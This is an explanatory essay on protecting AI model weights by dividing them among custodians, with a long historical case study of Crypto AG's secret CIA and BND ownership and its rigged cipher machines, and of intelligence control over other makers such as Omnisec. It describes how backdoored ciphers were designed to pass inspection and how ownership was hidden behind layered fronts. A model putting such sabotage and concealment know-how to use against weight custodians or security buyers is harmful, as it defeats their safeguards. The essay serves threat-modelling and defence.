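# Covert Compromise of Supposedly Independent Security Parties: The Historical Cases and What They Predict for Holders of AI Model Weights

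## Why security is divided among separate parties, and three ways the division fails

Organisations that guard something valuable often divide control over it so that no single insider, supplier or host can misuse it. A company may require two signatures on a large payment, and a government may buy equipment from rival suppliers. The division protects the owner only while the parties are separate. In several well-documented cases they were not, or an outsider secretly controlled one or more of them. These cases are relevant to AI because researchers have proposed dividing control over advanced models in much the same way.

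### Model weights and the case for splitting them

An AI model is stored mostly as numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) estimates that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, and cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights avoids that expense and, according to RAND, then needs only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is the layout of the model's calculation, which the structure of the weights may reveal. RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

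The developer cannot undo such a theft, because copied weights keep working on the thief's machines, free of every restriction the developer places on its own service. The developer may not even notice the theft, because an intruder can copy weights without altering the original file, as the trade publication SecurityWeek pointed out. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

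Weights do have one property that helps a defender, which is that they form a single digital artifact. The know-how behind a model is spread across source code, documents and people's heads, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) explains. A developer can lock the weights up, and can also divide them. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a plan to divide the weights of a system that several governments would build together. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) Each founding state would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of those states, or six of the nine that the plan names. The plan, which is to be followed only "if technically feasible", aims to stop the United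 States, which would host half of the project's computing, from taking the system for itself.

A weight custodian is any organisation that stores or computes on a model's weights, or one share of them, for the developer. The custodians are states in the Forethought plan, but they could also be cloud companies.

### Secret sharing, computation on shares and shared wallets

Secret sharing splits a secret among several custodians. The standard method, which Shamir published in 1979 in *How to Share a Secret*, turns the secret into n shares so that any k of them can rebuild it, while k − 1 of them reveal nothing about it. The number k is the threshold, and the arrangement is called a k-of-n scheme. Cutting a file into pieces and giving one to each custodian is a poor alternative, because every piece exposes some of the contents and losing one piece makes the whole file unrecoverable.

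A 2-of-3 scheme needs only a straight line, since two points fix a line and one point does not. Suppose the secret is 7. The person who sets up the scheme, the dealer, picks a random slope, say 3, and takes the line y = 7 + 3x. All arithmetic is modulo 11, so only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The three custodians receive the height of the line at x = 1, x = 2 and x = 3:

- Custodian 1 holds 10.
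- Custodian 2 holds 2, because 13 leaves a remainder of 2.
- Custodian 3 holds 5, because 16 leaves a remainder of 5.

The secret is the height at x = 0, which nobody receives. If custodians 1 and 2 pool their shares, they see the height change from 10 to 2 in one step. The slope is therefore −8, which equals 3 modulo 11, and subtracting 3 from 10 gives the secret, 7. Custodian 1's share alone is consistent with all eleven possible secrets, each with exactly one slope. For example, a secret of 0 requires a slope of 10, and a secret of 4 requires a slope of 6. Because the dealer chose the slope at random, all eleven secrets remain equally likely, however much computing power custodian 1 has. For a higher threshold k, the dealer replaces the line with a polynomial of degree k − 1, which takes k points to determine.

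Each share made this way is as large as the secret, so a developer with terabytes of weights would more likely encrypt the file and split only the short key among the custodians, which is the use Shamir mainly had in mind. But whenever k custodians rebuild the key and decrypt the file to run the model, some machine holds a complete copy of the weights, and whoever controls that machine can take it.

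Multi-party computation (MPC) removes this moment of exposure, because the parties compute on their shares without ever combining them. To add two numbers, each party adds its shares of them, and the results are shares of the sum. Multiplication and more complicated steps require the parties to exchange messages. Lindell, in *Secure Multiparty Computation*, names two important requirements, privacy (each party learns only its own output) and correctness (that output is right). *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) describes how MPC applies to a language model, with several parties holding shares of both the weights and the user's input. MPC is slower than ordinary computation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) report in *From Models to Services* that the first run of a 7-billion-parameter model under three-party MPC took about five minutes per token.

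Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, consider cryptographic sharing impractical at scale and divide the model by layers instead. Each participant runs a few consecutive layers and passes the result on. An attacker could defeat this division alone by leaving and rejoining under new names until it had collected every layer. The protocol therefore repeatedly scrambles the weights on both sides of each boundary between participants, using a random matrix on one side and its inverse on the other. The two cancel, so the model's outputs stay the same, but layers copied at different times no longer fit together. In tests on two small models, scrambling every 30 seconds added 3% to response time, and an attacker who tried to repair mismatched layers by further training needed at least 60% of the data required to train from scratch. Shamir had similarly suggested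 issuing new shares from time to time, so that shares stolen in different periods could not be combined. Neither remedy helps against an adversary who controls enough of the parties at the same time, and Long and colleagues assume that any attacker has only a small fraction of the machines.

Thresholds are already used to control money. A multisignature wallet is a digital-asset account that moves funds only when a set number of separate keys sign, for instance two out of three. Each holder has a complete key rather than a share of one, and software on the blockchain counts the signatures. Other services use MPC to split a single signing key among parties. According to *P²RAG* (2026), a paper on private document search, Coinbase divides the work between its own server and the customer's device. NIST (2026), the American standards institute, has issued its first call for threshold schemes.

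### Certificate authorities, where one party is enough

The web divides trust differently. When a browser connects to a bank's website, it needs evidence that the encryption key it receives belongs to the bank and not an impostor. A certificate authority (CA) supplies this evidence by checking who controls the site's name and signing a certificate, a small file that ties the name to the key. Each major browser or operating-system maker runs a root programme, through which it admits, supervises and removes the CAs its software trusts.

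With few exceptions, any certificate authority (CA) that a browser trusts can vouch for any website, regardless of which CA the site's owner chose. An adversary who controls one CA can therefore issue a certificate for a bank and, with access to the traffic, pose as the bank, even if every other CA is honest.

Public certificate logs partly fix this weakness. A log is a record that anyone can read and nobody should be able to delete from, and major browsers now reject certificates without proof of logging. The bank can watch the logs for certificates it never requested. Many companies run such logs, and *Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data* (2019) assumes that, with enough auditors, tampering will almost certainly be discovered. A CA can still issue a false certificate, but the logs shorten the time before somebody notices, and a browser maker can then stop trusting that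 CA. A developer whose model weights are stolen has no comparable way to make the stolen copy useless.

### The non-collusion assumption

Every threshold system assumes that no single adversary ever controls k or more of the parties. This is called the non-collusion assumption. *Silent Guardians* (2026), a paper on private computation by two servers, describes the smallest case, in which the two servers can rebuild the secret together but neither can alone. Better mathematics cannot remove the assumption, because a scheme that lets k custodians rebuild a secret for a good reason also lets them do it for a bad one. Cryptographers can make colluding servers prove that their results are correct, as the same paper notes, but cannot keep the secret from servers that together hold enough shares to rebuild it.

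So the assumption needs other support, which in the technical literature consists mostly of facts about companies. *MORSE* (2024) places its two servers with different cloud providers and argues that neither would dare to propose collusion to the other, because a provider that revealed its share would give a rival evidence for a privacy-law complaint and a chance to take its customers. *Private Queries on Public Certificate Transparency Data* makes a similar argument based on competition between log operators. *P²RAG* repeats reasons given by Microsoft researchers: collusion may be physically infeasible, too costly, illegal or contrary to the parties' interests, and attackers who break into different systems separately may be unable to coordinate.

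These are reasonable arguments against a deal between two rivals, but they are much weaker against the other ways the division can fail. A company cannot denounce its competitor for a leak that neither has noticed. The argument about coordination assumes that different people attack each company, but a single intelligence service inside both does not need to coordinate with anyone. If the same owner controls both companies, they are not rivals.

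Internet engineers have been more open about this than most cryptographers. *Partitioning as an Architecture for Privacy*, a 2024 document from the Internet Architecture Board, says that no technical protocol measure can currently guarantee that two entities are not colluding. It recommends contracts, audits and more parties. But one participant in the mailing-list discussion *Possible IAB Adoption of draft-kpw-iab-privacy-partitioning* objected that in existing services, the two relay operators whose separation protects the user have a contract with each other. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) says that having different parts of the same organisation run the two servers has some value because it removes a single point of vulnerability, but that using separate organisations is significantly stronger.

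### Three kinds of failure, and what each is evidence for

In a single-party compromise, an adversary controls one trusted party and the others are untouched. Crypto AG, a cipher-machine maker that two intelligence services secretly owned, is the most famous example. A 2-of-3 scheme survives this kind of failure because one share is useless without a second.

In a joint compromise, one adversary controls several parties that really are separate organisations, perhaps by breaking into each of them. Once it controls k of them, it can recover the secret, even if every custodian's management is honest and has kept its contract.

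Separation is nominal when the parties share an owner, an operator or a machine, so that there are fewer independent parties than claimed from the start. This was the case at Multichain, a digital-asset service whose key holders were supposed to be separate but were not.

How much a compromised party matters also depends on how the system combines the parties. Let p be the probability that an adversary controls any given party during some period, and suppose for the moment that the failures are independent. If the adversary needs all of k particular parties, the probability of success is p^k. If any one of n parties will do, it is 1 − (1 − p)^n, since (1 − p)^n is the probability that every party holds out. With p = 0.05 the two diverge quickly:

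| Number of parties | Adversary needs all of them | Adversary needs any one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 5 | about 1 in 3 million | 22.6% |
| 10 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 40.1% |

Adding parties makes the first system safer and the second more dangerous. A 2-of-3 scheme doesn't quite fit the table, because the adversary can choose among three pairs of custodians. The probability that at least two of the three fail is 0.725%. That figure assumes the custodians fail independently, which would not hold if, for example, they all used software with the same flaw. Separation that is only nominal is even more damaging. If two of the three custodians secretly have the same owner, whoever controls that owner holds two shares, and the probability rises back to 5%, as if the secret had never been divided. If the owner is itself the adversary, it has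 had enough shares to recover the secret from the start.

The famous cases differ in what they are evidence for. A government that bought all its cipher machines from one maker had a single point of failure, and a browser that trusts a hundred CAs has a hundred such points. In both cases the adversary needed only one success, which a threshold scheme is meant to survive. Such cases help estimate p, the chance of losing one custodian, but they do not show that an adversary would compromise k of them. Evidence on that has to come from cases of joint compromise and nominal separation, which call for different precautions. An ownership check can expose a common owner but will not find an intruder, and stronger computer security at each custodian does not address common ownership.

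## Crypto AG: a cipher-machine maker secretly owned by two intelligence services

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that made cipher machines, which governments, armies and embassies used to encrypt their messages. From June 1970 the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), each owned half of it, and from 1994 the CIA owned all of it. Neither the customers nor most of the staff knew this. Checking who owns a supplier is an obvious precaution, but the Swiss federal police could not identify Crypto AG's owners when they tried in 1994 with the justice ministry's help.

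Most of the evidence comes from the two agencies' internal papers. The main one is a CIA history of nearly 100 pages, dated 2004 and titled *MINERVA* after the company's code name, to which German officials later added their own assessments. Journalists obtained these papers and published extracts in February 2020. The most detailed public account is *Operation RUBICON* by Crypto Museum, which advised the journalists on technical matters. The parliamentary committee that oversees Swiss intelligence, the GPDel, also read the CIA history and had no doubt that it was authentic. But the GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) warns that the history's statements about Switzerland are often imprecise and that some details are demonstrably false. Crypto Museum also found that the history wrongly dates an important American cryptographer's death to 1979, the year he left his job; he lived another ten years.

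### A handshake, then a contract

The company's founder, Boris Hagelin, was a Swedish engineer whose M-209 machine the US Army used in the Second World War. His friend William Friedman was a cryptologist in the American codebreaking service that became the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1952. According to Crypto Museum, that service could read the secret traffic of most countries after the war, largely because those countries used Hagelin's older machines. His new model, the CX-52, threatened to end this because its wheels moved irregularly, which defeated the existing methods of attack.

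In January 1950 Friedman proposed that Hagelin sell only "readable" machines, whose messages American codebreakers could solve, and let the CIA control sales of the new model, in return for $700,000. An American committee rejected the proposal because its members did not trust Hagelin. Hagelin went home and acted as if they had accepted, passing on details of his customers and, in 1952, a nearly finished CX-52. The two sides reviewed the understanding several times during the 1950s without writing it down.

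Dobson, Dymydiuk and Mainwaring's *Operation Rubicon* dates the agreement to 1953 and attributes its limited success to the NSA's unwillingness to share information and Hagelin's growing impatience with the limits on his sales. In 1957, with unsold machines piling up, Hagelin secretly sold 347 of the new model to countries on the American list of denied buyers.

The CIA replaced its informal agreement with Hagelin with a licensing agreement on 10 November 1960. Hagelin kept the company and could sell anything to NATO members, Switzerland and Sweden. A chart attached to the contract restricted sales to everyone else. In return, he received $600,000 for lost business and $75,000 a year as a consultant. When the NSA asked for stricter limits in 1963, the CIA and NSA also agreed to rewrite the instruction manuals so that different customers would get different ideas of how to use the same machine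 securely.

Before Crypto AG moved to electronics, the Americans had mostly kept good machines away from certain countries. Crypto AG's engineers had almost no experience with electronics, so in 1965 the NSA supplied the encrypting logic for the company's first electronic machine. From then on, the agencies could put a weakness of their own design into the machines of any country that bought from Crypto AG. Crypto Museum describes this as an unexpected bonus.

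### The purchase of June 1970

In January 1967 an official of the French cipher bureau offered to buy the company on behalf of the French and German governments. Hagelin, by then 74, told the CIA, and more than two years of hesitation followed. The NSA told the Germans in March 1969 that it was not interested, but reconsidered that autumn when they seemed ready to go ahead. The Americans were willing to join, but only without the French. The BND was short of money and asked the electronics company Siemens to become half-owner. Siemens backed out in December, and the German chancellor's intelligence coordinator found the money.

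Hagelin sold Crypto AG on 4 June 1970 for 25 million Swiss francs. Crypto Museum puts this at about $7 million, with each agency paying half, but *The CIA rigged foreign spy devices for years* (Kornbluh, 2020) gives the price as $5.75 million.

Hagelin had already set up part of the disguise to save tax. Crypto AG belonged to a Liechtenstein holding company, which appeared to belong to Anstalt Domar, a legal entity created by the Liechtenstein law firm Marxer and Goop. But Domar had signed its rights away on a form with a blank space for the new owner's name. Control depended on bearer shares, which belong to whoever has the paper certificates, so no public register recorded who held them. If anyone asked, the lawyers could say they did not discuss their clients' affairs.

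The BND added further layers. It sent its money through the German federal property administration, which it often used as a front, to a Munich fiduciary called Deutsche Treuhand Gesellschaft (DTG). A fiduciary holds property on behalf of someone else. DTG paid Hagelin's foundation, received the signed form from the law firm's entity and passed it to the property administration, which passed it to the BND. On 12 June the BND transferred half of the shares to the CIA in a secret memorandum. Each intermediary could see only one step along the chain:

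| Party | Apparent owner from its position |
|---|---|
| The public | Anstalt Domar, the law firm's entity |
| Marxer and Goop, the law firm | DTG, the fiduciary |
| DTG | The German federal property administration |
| Motorola's chief executive, whose firm built some of the machines | Siemens |
| French and Swedish intelligence, in the official version | Siemens |

An honest lawyer or accountant in this chain could have answered an investigator truthfully and still given the wrong name.

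Siemens was the cover story in case anyone questioned who owned Crypto AG. The story was credible because Siemens did provide the company with an advisory board and several senior managers. The BND's codebreaking office passed its designs to the company through that board. The NSA's designs came through a CIA front company, Intercom Associates, either directly or via Motorola. In 2000 Crypto AG's chief executive, Armin Huber, even cited its Liechtenstein holding company as a reason why no third party could be involved.

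### How to rig a machine that passes inspection

Crypto AG's electronic machines produced a long stream of key bits and combined it with the message. In the simplest version, the machine adds each key bit to a message bit under the rule that 1 + 1 = 0. The recipient's machine produces the same stream and adds it again, which restores the message. The message is secure only if nobody else can predict the stream.

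A circuit called a shift register can generate such a stream. A toy version holds four bits, starting at 1000. At each step it outputs the leftmost bit, moves the others one place to the left and fills the gap on the right with the sum of two of the old bits, counting 1 + 1 as 0. If it adds the first and second bits, it outputs 100010011010111 before repeating, and those 15 bits are the longest cycle a register of this kind and size can have. If the designer changes one connection so that it adds the first and third bits instead, the output is 100010, repeated every six bits.

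A repeating key is dangerous because two parts of a message are then encrypted with the same key bits. Adding the two encrypted parts together cancels the key and leaves the sum of two pieces of ordinary text, which a codebreaker can then separate by guessing likely words.

Any engineer would notice a six-bit cycle, so a real flaw has to be much better hidden. *Crypto AG Was Owned by the CIA* (Schneier, 2020) quotes the Washington Post's explanation that a clever mathematician could design a circuit whose output seemed endlessly random but repeated often enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern. Peter Jenks of the NSA had tried a related idea in 1965 on the mechanical CX-52, which produced a short cycle at some settings. He lengthened the cycle, which looked like an improvement, but his change made the wheels move in a predictable way that he could attack. Crypto AG advertised the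 modified machine as a more secure model, and customers ordered it in quantity.

Most of the rigged machines had weak algorithms, which anyone who understood the weakness and had enough computing power could exploit. Some journalists later wrote that the machines transmitted their secret key along with each message, but Crypto Museum knows of only one that did, a voice encryptor that hid the key in the signal at the start of a transmission. Denmark, Sweden, France and the Netherlands, which cooperated with Germany in a secret alliance called Maximator, could also break Crypto AG's ciphers. In 1978 Yugoslav officials showed two of the company's employees their own solution to one machine. So Dobson and colleagues go too far when they write that only American and German intelligence could read the rigged machines.

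The company sold strong and weak versions of its machines at the same time. The partners first agreed that all NATO countries, along with Sweden and Switzerland, could have the strong ones. The NSA then kept removing allies from that group, including Italy, Spain, Greece, Turkey and eventually Belgium. The BND objected because it did not want to sell weak equipment to its allies.

### What the agencies could read

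Crypto Museum reports from the leaked papers that by 1977 the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted. Without Crypto AG, the figure would have been an estimated 29% or less. If both numbers are right, the company accounted for about half of the intercepted enciphered messages the NSA could read.

Figures from the end of that decade help separate the effect of the rigging from the effect of the equipment's age. The NSA could read 82% of the traffic from Hagelin's older mechanical machines, many of which were weak even without an intelligence service's interference. It could read 50% of the traffic from the CX-52, the model that had worried Friedman, and 96% from the electronic machines that the agencies had influenced. It could read 7% of the traffic from new machines made by Gretag, a Swiss competitor that the agencies did not control.

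Iran was the best source of intelligence. Crypto Museum reports that the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages in 1988, or 80–90% of Iran's total traffic. Kornbluh gives a figure of more than 19,000 for the whole eight-year Iran–Iraq War, which implies a much lower rate of decryption.

Crypto AG was also profitable. Nehring (2020), in *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?*, puts its 1975 sales at over 51 million Swiss francs (about $19 million) and describes BND agents handing over the CIA's share of the profits in cash in underground garages. He counts more than 120 customer countries, while Dobson and colleagues count over sixty. The CIA history notes with satisfaction, in a passage that SecureWorld reproduces, that foreign governments were paying "good money" to be spied on.

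These percentages come from the agencies' own documents, which were written partly to record a success. The 29% is an estimate of something that never happened, so nobody could have measured it. The figures also leave out most of the German results, because the BND's codebreakers did not share them and the CIA never learned how successful they were. Crypto Museum's account, last updated in September 2025, still lists the CIA history as an unreleased draft, so outsiders cannot check the basis for its numbers. There is much stronger evidence that messages encrypted on the machines could be read. The GPDel knows of specific cases in which Swiss officials and the Swiss army benefited greatly from decrypting foreign traffic with knowledge of the same flaws.

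### Complaints from customers and engineers

Some people discovered the flaws. Crypto AG employed capable engineers who wanted to sell good machines, and several of its customers had their own codebreakers.

Peter Frutiger, the head of research and development, repaired at least two rigged products in the 1970s after customers noticed they were weak. One was a voice encryptor used by the Syrian army, and after his repair the NSA could no longer follow Syrian traffic. Heinz Wagner, the chief executive, fired Frutiger in March 1977. The CIA and the NSA opposed the firing because they thought a resentful former employee would be more dangerous than a disobedient one. The GPDel found that, in the same year, the company's former head of development told the Swiss federal police that German and American intelligence organisations owned Crypto AG and were ordering it to weaken machines meant for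 export.

He was right on every point, and the police took him seriously enough to ask the army's signals office for a technical opinion. In 1979 the office recommended obtaining a suspect machine from abroad, but it did not get a suitable one until 1982. A year later it reported that, even with a specific allegation and the machine itself, it could neither prove nor rule out tampering. Its engineers found, however, that the circuit did not match the description in the user documentation.

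In 1978 Egypt complained about a teleprinter encryption device. Jürg Spörndli, an engineer who did not know who really owned the company, designed changes that made it impenetrable. The NSA had prepared its own fix, which strengthened the device but still left its messages readable, and after an internal fight the company delivered the NSA's version. The following February Spörndli found that he could break the HC-500 series, Crypto AG's best-selling line, with just 100 characters of known plaintext (message text the attacker already knows or can guess). The company had sold more than 1,700 of these machines. The NSA again supplied a replacement algorithm.

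Argentina's navy found the same weakness in June 1979 and summoned Wagner to Buenos Aires. He offered the NSA's repair, and the Argentines accepted it. According to Crypto Museum, their real aim was to be able to attack their neighbours' messages and to have Crypto AG promise not to warn those neighbours.

Mengia Caflisch, whom Wagner had hired in 1978, broke the repaired HC-500 algorithm and then designed a data encryptor whose output the NSA could not read. By the time the agency had a weaker chip ready, production had gone too far to stop, and 50 secure units left the factory. The partners accepted this because the buyers were banks.

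The owners needed a mathematician whom both customers and colleagues would believe. With help from Swedish intelligence, they recruited Kjell-Ove Widman, a professor at Linköping, who stayed for about 15 years. He told customers openly that the old algorithms were weak, explained that they predated him, and promised something better. His replacement algorithm, released in 1981, could withstand an advanced known-plaintext attack, but Western intelligence could read messages encrypted with it as easily as before. Inside the company, he had to persuade engineers to accept his changes to designs they knew were sound.

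Widman's hardest test came after the Falklands War of 1982, when the Argentines learned that Britain had been reading their messages. Kornbluh writes that the United States passed intercepts to Britain, while Crypto Museum reports that the NSA refused to help and that the Dutch navy shared its methods with Britain instead. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed the navy's old analogue voice scramblers, which really were insecure. He assured the Argentines that the digital machines were safe, and they kept buying them.

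The algorithms repaired after each complaint took the agencies more computing power to break. But a customer who received a stronger machine had no way to know whether it was strong enough.

### The arrest of Hans Bühler

Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who did not know who owned the company, flew to Tehran on 14 March 1992, and the Iranian authorities arrested him before he could return. Dobson and colleagues attribute the arrest to Iranian suspicions about the machines. But Crypto Museum lists the charges as spying, bribery, illegal contacts and the use of alcohol, with no mention of rigged equipment. The CIA later concluded that Iran probably wanted someone to exchange for an Iranian whom the Swiss had arrested. Bühler spent about nine months in prison. The BND paid the whole $1 million bail after the White House refused to let the CIA contribute half.

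Bühler came home in January 1993 convinced that the company had done too little for him. Crypto AG dismissed him in March, again over the secret owners' objections, and he began talking to the press and to Frutiger. On 23 March 1994 he said on Swiss and Austrian television that the BND, not Siemens, was behind Crypto AG.

The federal police had already opened a new inquiry. Between March and November 1994 they questioned Bühler again, along with 20 current and former employees, directors and members of the advisory board. Two people described manipulated machines and the rest had only heard rumours. Investigators also found hints that the company was selling two grades of encryption. They traced the company's ownership as far as a Liechtenstein foundation with West German capital, but said in their final report of 3 May 1995 that they could not identify the true owners. Two years later, at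 Crypto AG's request, they sent the company a letter summarising their inconclusive findings.

Their own government withheld information that might have helped them. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since the autumn of 1993 that American and German agencies owned the company, but it told the police it had no indication that foreign intelligence services were behind Crypto AG. The GPDel concluded that the service had put its access to intelligence and its good relations with the Americans ahead of a criminal inquiry, and that it had no authority to do so.

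This result casts doubt on ownership checks. The police could summon directors for questioning and had a minister's support, while a developer vetting a weight custodian would normally have to rely on public registers and the custodian's own answers.

### One owner instead of two

After the Bühler affair, the BND considered the operation too risky. The profits that had once paid for other BND operations had also disappeared, and the company would soon need new capital. Since reunification, Germany had become less comfortable with spying on its European partners. The two agencies agreed in December 1993 that the BND would leave, and the CIA became sole owner on 30 June 1994, at a valuation of $17.1 million.

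Widman left six months later with mixed feelings. He had seen joint ownership as a way for each agency to keep the other honest, and now the CIA alone would decide who received weak machines. According to a BND officer whose account Crypto Museum cites, the Americans altered some of the algorithms after the separation so that the Germans could no longer break them. The CIA maintains that it went on sharing the intelligence as agreed. Joint ownership had in any case protected only the two agencies' interests, not those of the customers.

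On 10 December 1995 the Baltimore Sun published the most damaging report on Crypto AG up to that point. Its reporters had the minutes of an August 1975 meeting at Motorola, which listed an NSA cryptographer, Nora Mackebee, among the people advising on Crypto AG's new machines. Crypto AG called a connection with the NSA "pure invention" and stayed in business.

The operation eventually became less valuable because strong encryption became available to everyone through public standards and software, and traffic moved to fibre-optic cables and mobile networks, where it was harder to intercept. In 2018 a Swedish entrepreneur took over Crypto AG's products, and the old company went into liquidation the following year.

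### Exposure in 2020 and what Switzerland knew

The full story appeared on 11 February 2020, when *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) described the CIA history in the Washington Post, alongside reports by the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television. The American government has not opened its files. The Black Vault has published a request for documents on Crypto AG, which the CIA answered with a "Glomar" response, the standard refusal to confirm or deny having any.

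The Swiss parliament's committee, the GPDel, interviewed 32 current and former officials and published its findings that November. Many of the crucial files were in a former command bunker where the intelligence service kept its most sensitive papers. They showed that the service had at first spied on Crypto AG to learn how to break its weak machines, and that after 2001 it did so with American consent. Because the two sides acted by agreement, the GPDel held that Switzerland shared responsibility for the company's actions. It considered the cooperation lawful but criticised the service for not informing successive defence ministers. In 2017 the service's director refused to accept a written note on the subject. The defence minister first heard about it in August 2019, after the service had learned that journalists were investigating.

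In June 2020 the Swiss government authorised prosecutors to investigate whether the company had broken export rules. Switzerland later closed the investigation (Swissinfo, *Switzerland closes investigation into CIA-linked encryption firm*).

The committee also found that Crypto AG had never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, although another Swiss maker had. It attributed this to Swiss experts' ability to inspect the equipment and influence its design. It recommended that the government buy encryption only from suppliers that develop and build it in Switzerland and are demonstrably Swiss-owned. Some evidence supports the requirement to develop and build in Switzerland. The ownership requirement is harder to apply, because the Swiss police had spent more than a year trying to establish who owned Crypto AG and failed.

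### Was it an open secret?

On the day of the exposure, Schneier wrote, "This isn't really news." He had a point about the rigging, which newspapers had been reporting since the 1990s, with named witnesses and at least one incriminating document. In 2015 the NSA posted some 7,600 documents on Friedman's career, including censored versions of his correspondence with Hagelin, which showed that some kind of understanding had existed. The German share in the ownership had been reported on television in 1994.

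Before 2020, however, the public had no proof that the CIA owned the company, and no way to tell how many machines were weak or how much the agencies were reading. Some governments knew much more than others. Britain received official briefings. Sweden and Switzerland learned the truth through insiders and had secure machines themselves, so they had little reason to warn anyone.

The target countries heard only rumours, which seldom made them change supplier. Iran had heard that American intelligence was reading messages encrypted on Crypto AG's machines and had questioned Bühler about it several times before his arrest, yet it remained one of the company's most loyal customers. Buyers stayed partly because many lacked the expertise to test a machine, and because Crypto AG could answer every complaint with an upgrade and a persuasive mathematician. They also had fewer alternatives than it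 seemed. When Chile threatened to buy from the American firm Datotek, Widman replied that Datotek would never get an export licence, knowing that the NSA would block it, and Chile stayed with Crypto AG.

Some customers acted on their doubts. Iraq began making its own equipment. After years of complaints, Egypt switched to an Austrian company, Mils Electronic, which the leaked papers list as another firm controlled by Western intelligence.

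## When changing supplier did not help: control across the cipher-machine market

A government that distrusted Crypto AG could buy its next machines elsewhere, or divide its traffic between two makers. Neither step helped if the second maker was also working with Western intelligence, and most of the known ones were. From the leaked CIA and BND papers, Crypto Museum has compiled a list of nineteen companies that made or sold cipher equipment:

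| Relation to Western intelligence | Companies |
|---|---|
| Owned | Crypto AG, Omnisec and one unnamed company |
| Under some control | ANT, Datotek, Hagenuk, Mils Electronic, Motorola, Nixdorf, Olympia, Philips, Rohde & Schwarz, Siemens, Telefunken, Telemit, Transvertex, TST Timmann |
| Outside control | Gretag, RanData |

Seventeen of the nineteen makers were compromised, so a customer who picked two at random had about an 80% chance (17/19 × 16/18) of picking two compromised makers and about a 0.6% chance of picking two sound ones. A customer leaving Crypto AG had 18 alternatives, 16 of which were compromised.

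In the 20% of cases where at least one of the two makers was sound, the customer's security still depended on how it used the machines. Sending half the messages on each machine would have exposed half of them whenever one maker was compromised. Encrypting every message twice, on one machine and then on the other with separate keys, would have forced a codebreaker to defeat both.

The 80% is a rough figure. The list is not exhaustive, and intelligence agencies' papers are likely to mention the companies the agencies dealt with. Crypto Museum's directory of manufacturers includes others, such as Racal and Harris. If ten more makers had been available and all of them were sound, the probability would fall to about a third. The list may also count one business twice, since ANT was formerly Telefunken, but merging the two only lowers the figure to 78%. Customers also did not choose at random,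 since Crypto AG alone supplied 70–80% of the non-communist market, according to *Maximator* (Jacobs, 2020), which is based largely on Dutch intelligence sources.

### What "control" meant

According to BND sources cited by Crypto Museum, Western services approached any company that wanted to develop or sell cipher equipment. They offered help with algorithms and export licences in return for machines whose encrypted messages they could read. Klaus Peter Timmann, who owned a small firm near Munich, agreed immediately, but the BND thought him unpredictable and placed one of its own engineers in the company. The engineer wrote the algorithms for several years. In the early 1990s the BND left the firm to the Americans.

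At Philips, the Dutch had control. The company had developed a secure machine called Aroflex for NATO and wanted a version it could sell commercially. Dutch naval codebreakers helped design that version's algorithm, and Jacobs explains how they broke it. Reading a message meant finding the one solvable case among 2^24 (about 17 million) systems of 150 simple equations. This was too much for the general-purpose computers of the time, so Philips's research laboratory designed a special chip. It needed 150 clock cycles for each system and ran at a million cycles a second, so the search took at most 42 minutes. The Dutch sold the finished device to the Americans and to several European services. The CIA history includes a complaint that the NSA and the German codebreakers were "forced to procure" it.

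One adversary did not control all seventeen compromised companies, at least not directly. Two of them, Siemens and Motorola, are on the list partly because they helped design Crypto AG's machines. In other cases, nobody outside the agencies knows what the control consisted of. A customer comparing suppliers would have struggled to discover any of this, because ownership records do not show planted engineers or informal agreements.

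### Omnisec and the end of Gretag's independence

Gretag was the main exception. Its founder, Edgar Gretener, refused to cooperate with the Americans, and after his death in 1958 the company passed to the Swiss chemical firm Ciba. The NSA could read very little of the traffic from Gretag's newer machines, so the company threatened the whole operation. Crypto Museum's *Gretag* reports that the BND tried to win over Gretag's engineers and then to buy the company. When this failed, the BND ran smear campaigns against Gretag's equipment, hoping customers would choose Crypto AG. A BND officer quoted by Crypto Museum recalled that Crypto AG also cut its prices to keep customers after Libya bought from Gretag and other countries threatened to follow.

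Gretag's owner had grown uncomfortable with the secrecy of the cipher business and the intelligence services' attention, which contributed to its decision in 1987 to sell the part serving foreign governments and armies to a new Swiss company, Omnisec. According to Crypto Museum's *Omnisec*, the new firm took over Gretag's customers, some of its patents and about ten of its employees. Governments that had chosen Gretag to avoid Crypto AG now had a supplier they had not chosen.

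On 25 November 2020 the Swiss broadcaster SRF reported that Omnisec had sold manipulated equipment too. Swissinfo's *Second Swiss firm allegedly sold encrypted spying devices* identifies the machines as the OC-500 series. The buyers included several Swiss federal agencies and UBS, the country's largest bank. Space War reports that Switzerland's intelligence agencies were also among the buyers. The authorities did not notice until the mid-2000s that the devices were insecure, and it is unclear whether they warned the bank. UBS told SRF it had no indication that sensitive data had been exposed.

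Ueli Maurer, a cryptologist at the technical university ETH Zurich who advised Omnisec from 1988 to 2015, told SRF that the NSA had contacted the company through him in 1989. According to Crypto Museum, he had previously denied any such contact, and he maintains that he turned the agency down. His account shows that the NSA was interested in Omnisec within two years of its founding, but not how the agency gained influence over the company. Sources also describe the outcome differently. Crypto Museum says in one place that the CIA owned the company and in another that it was under American control, while Swissinfo mentions only "ties" to American intelligence.

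Omnisec is a difficult case for the GPDel's advice to buy encryption from domestic makers, whose products Swiss experts could inspect. Omnisec was based near Zurich, but inspection did not keep its weak machines out of Swiss agencies. Inspection may have worked eventually, since the authorities did find the weakness.

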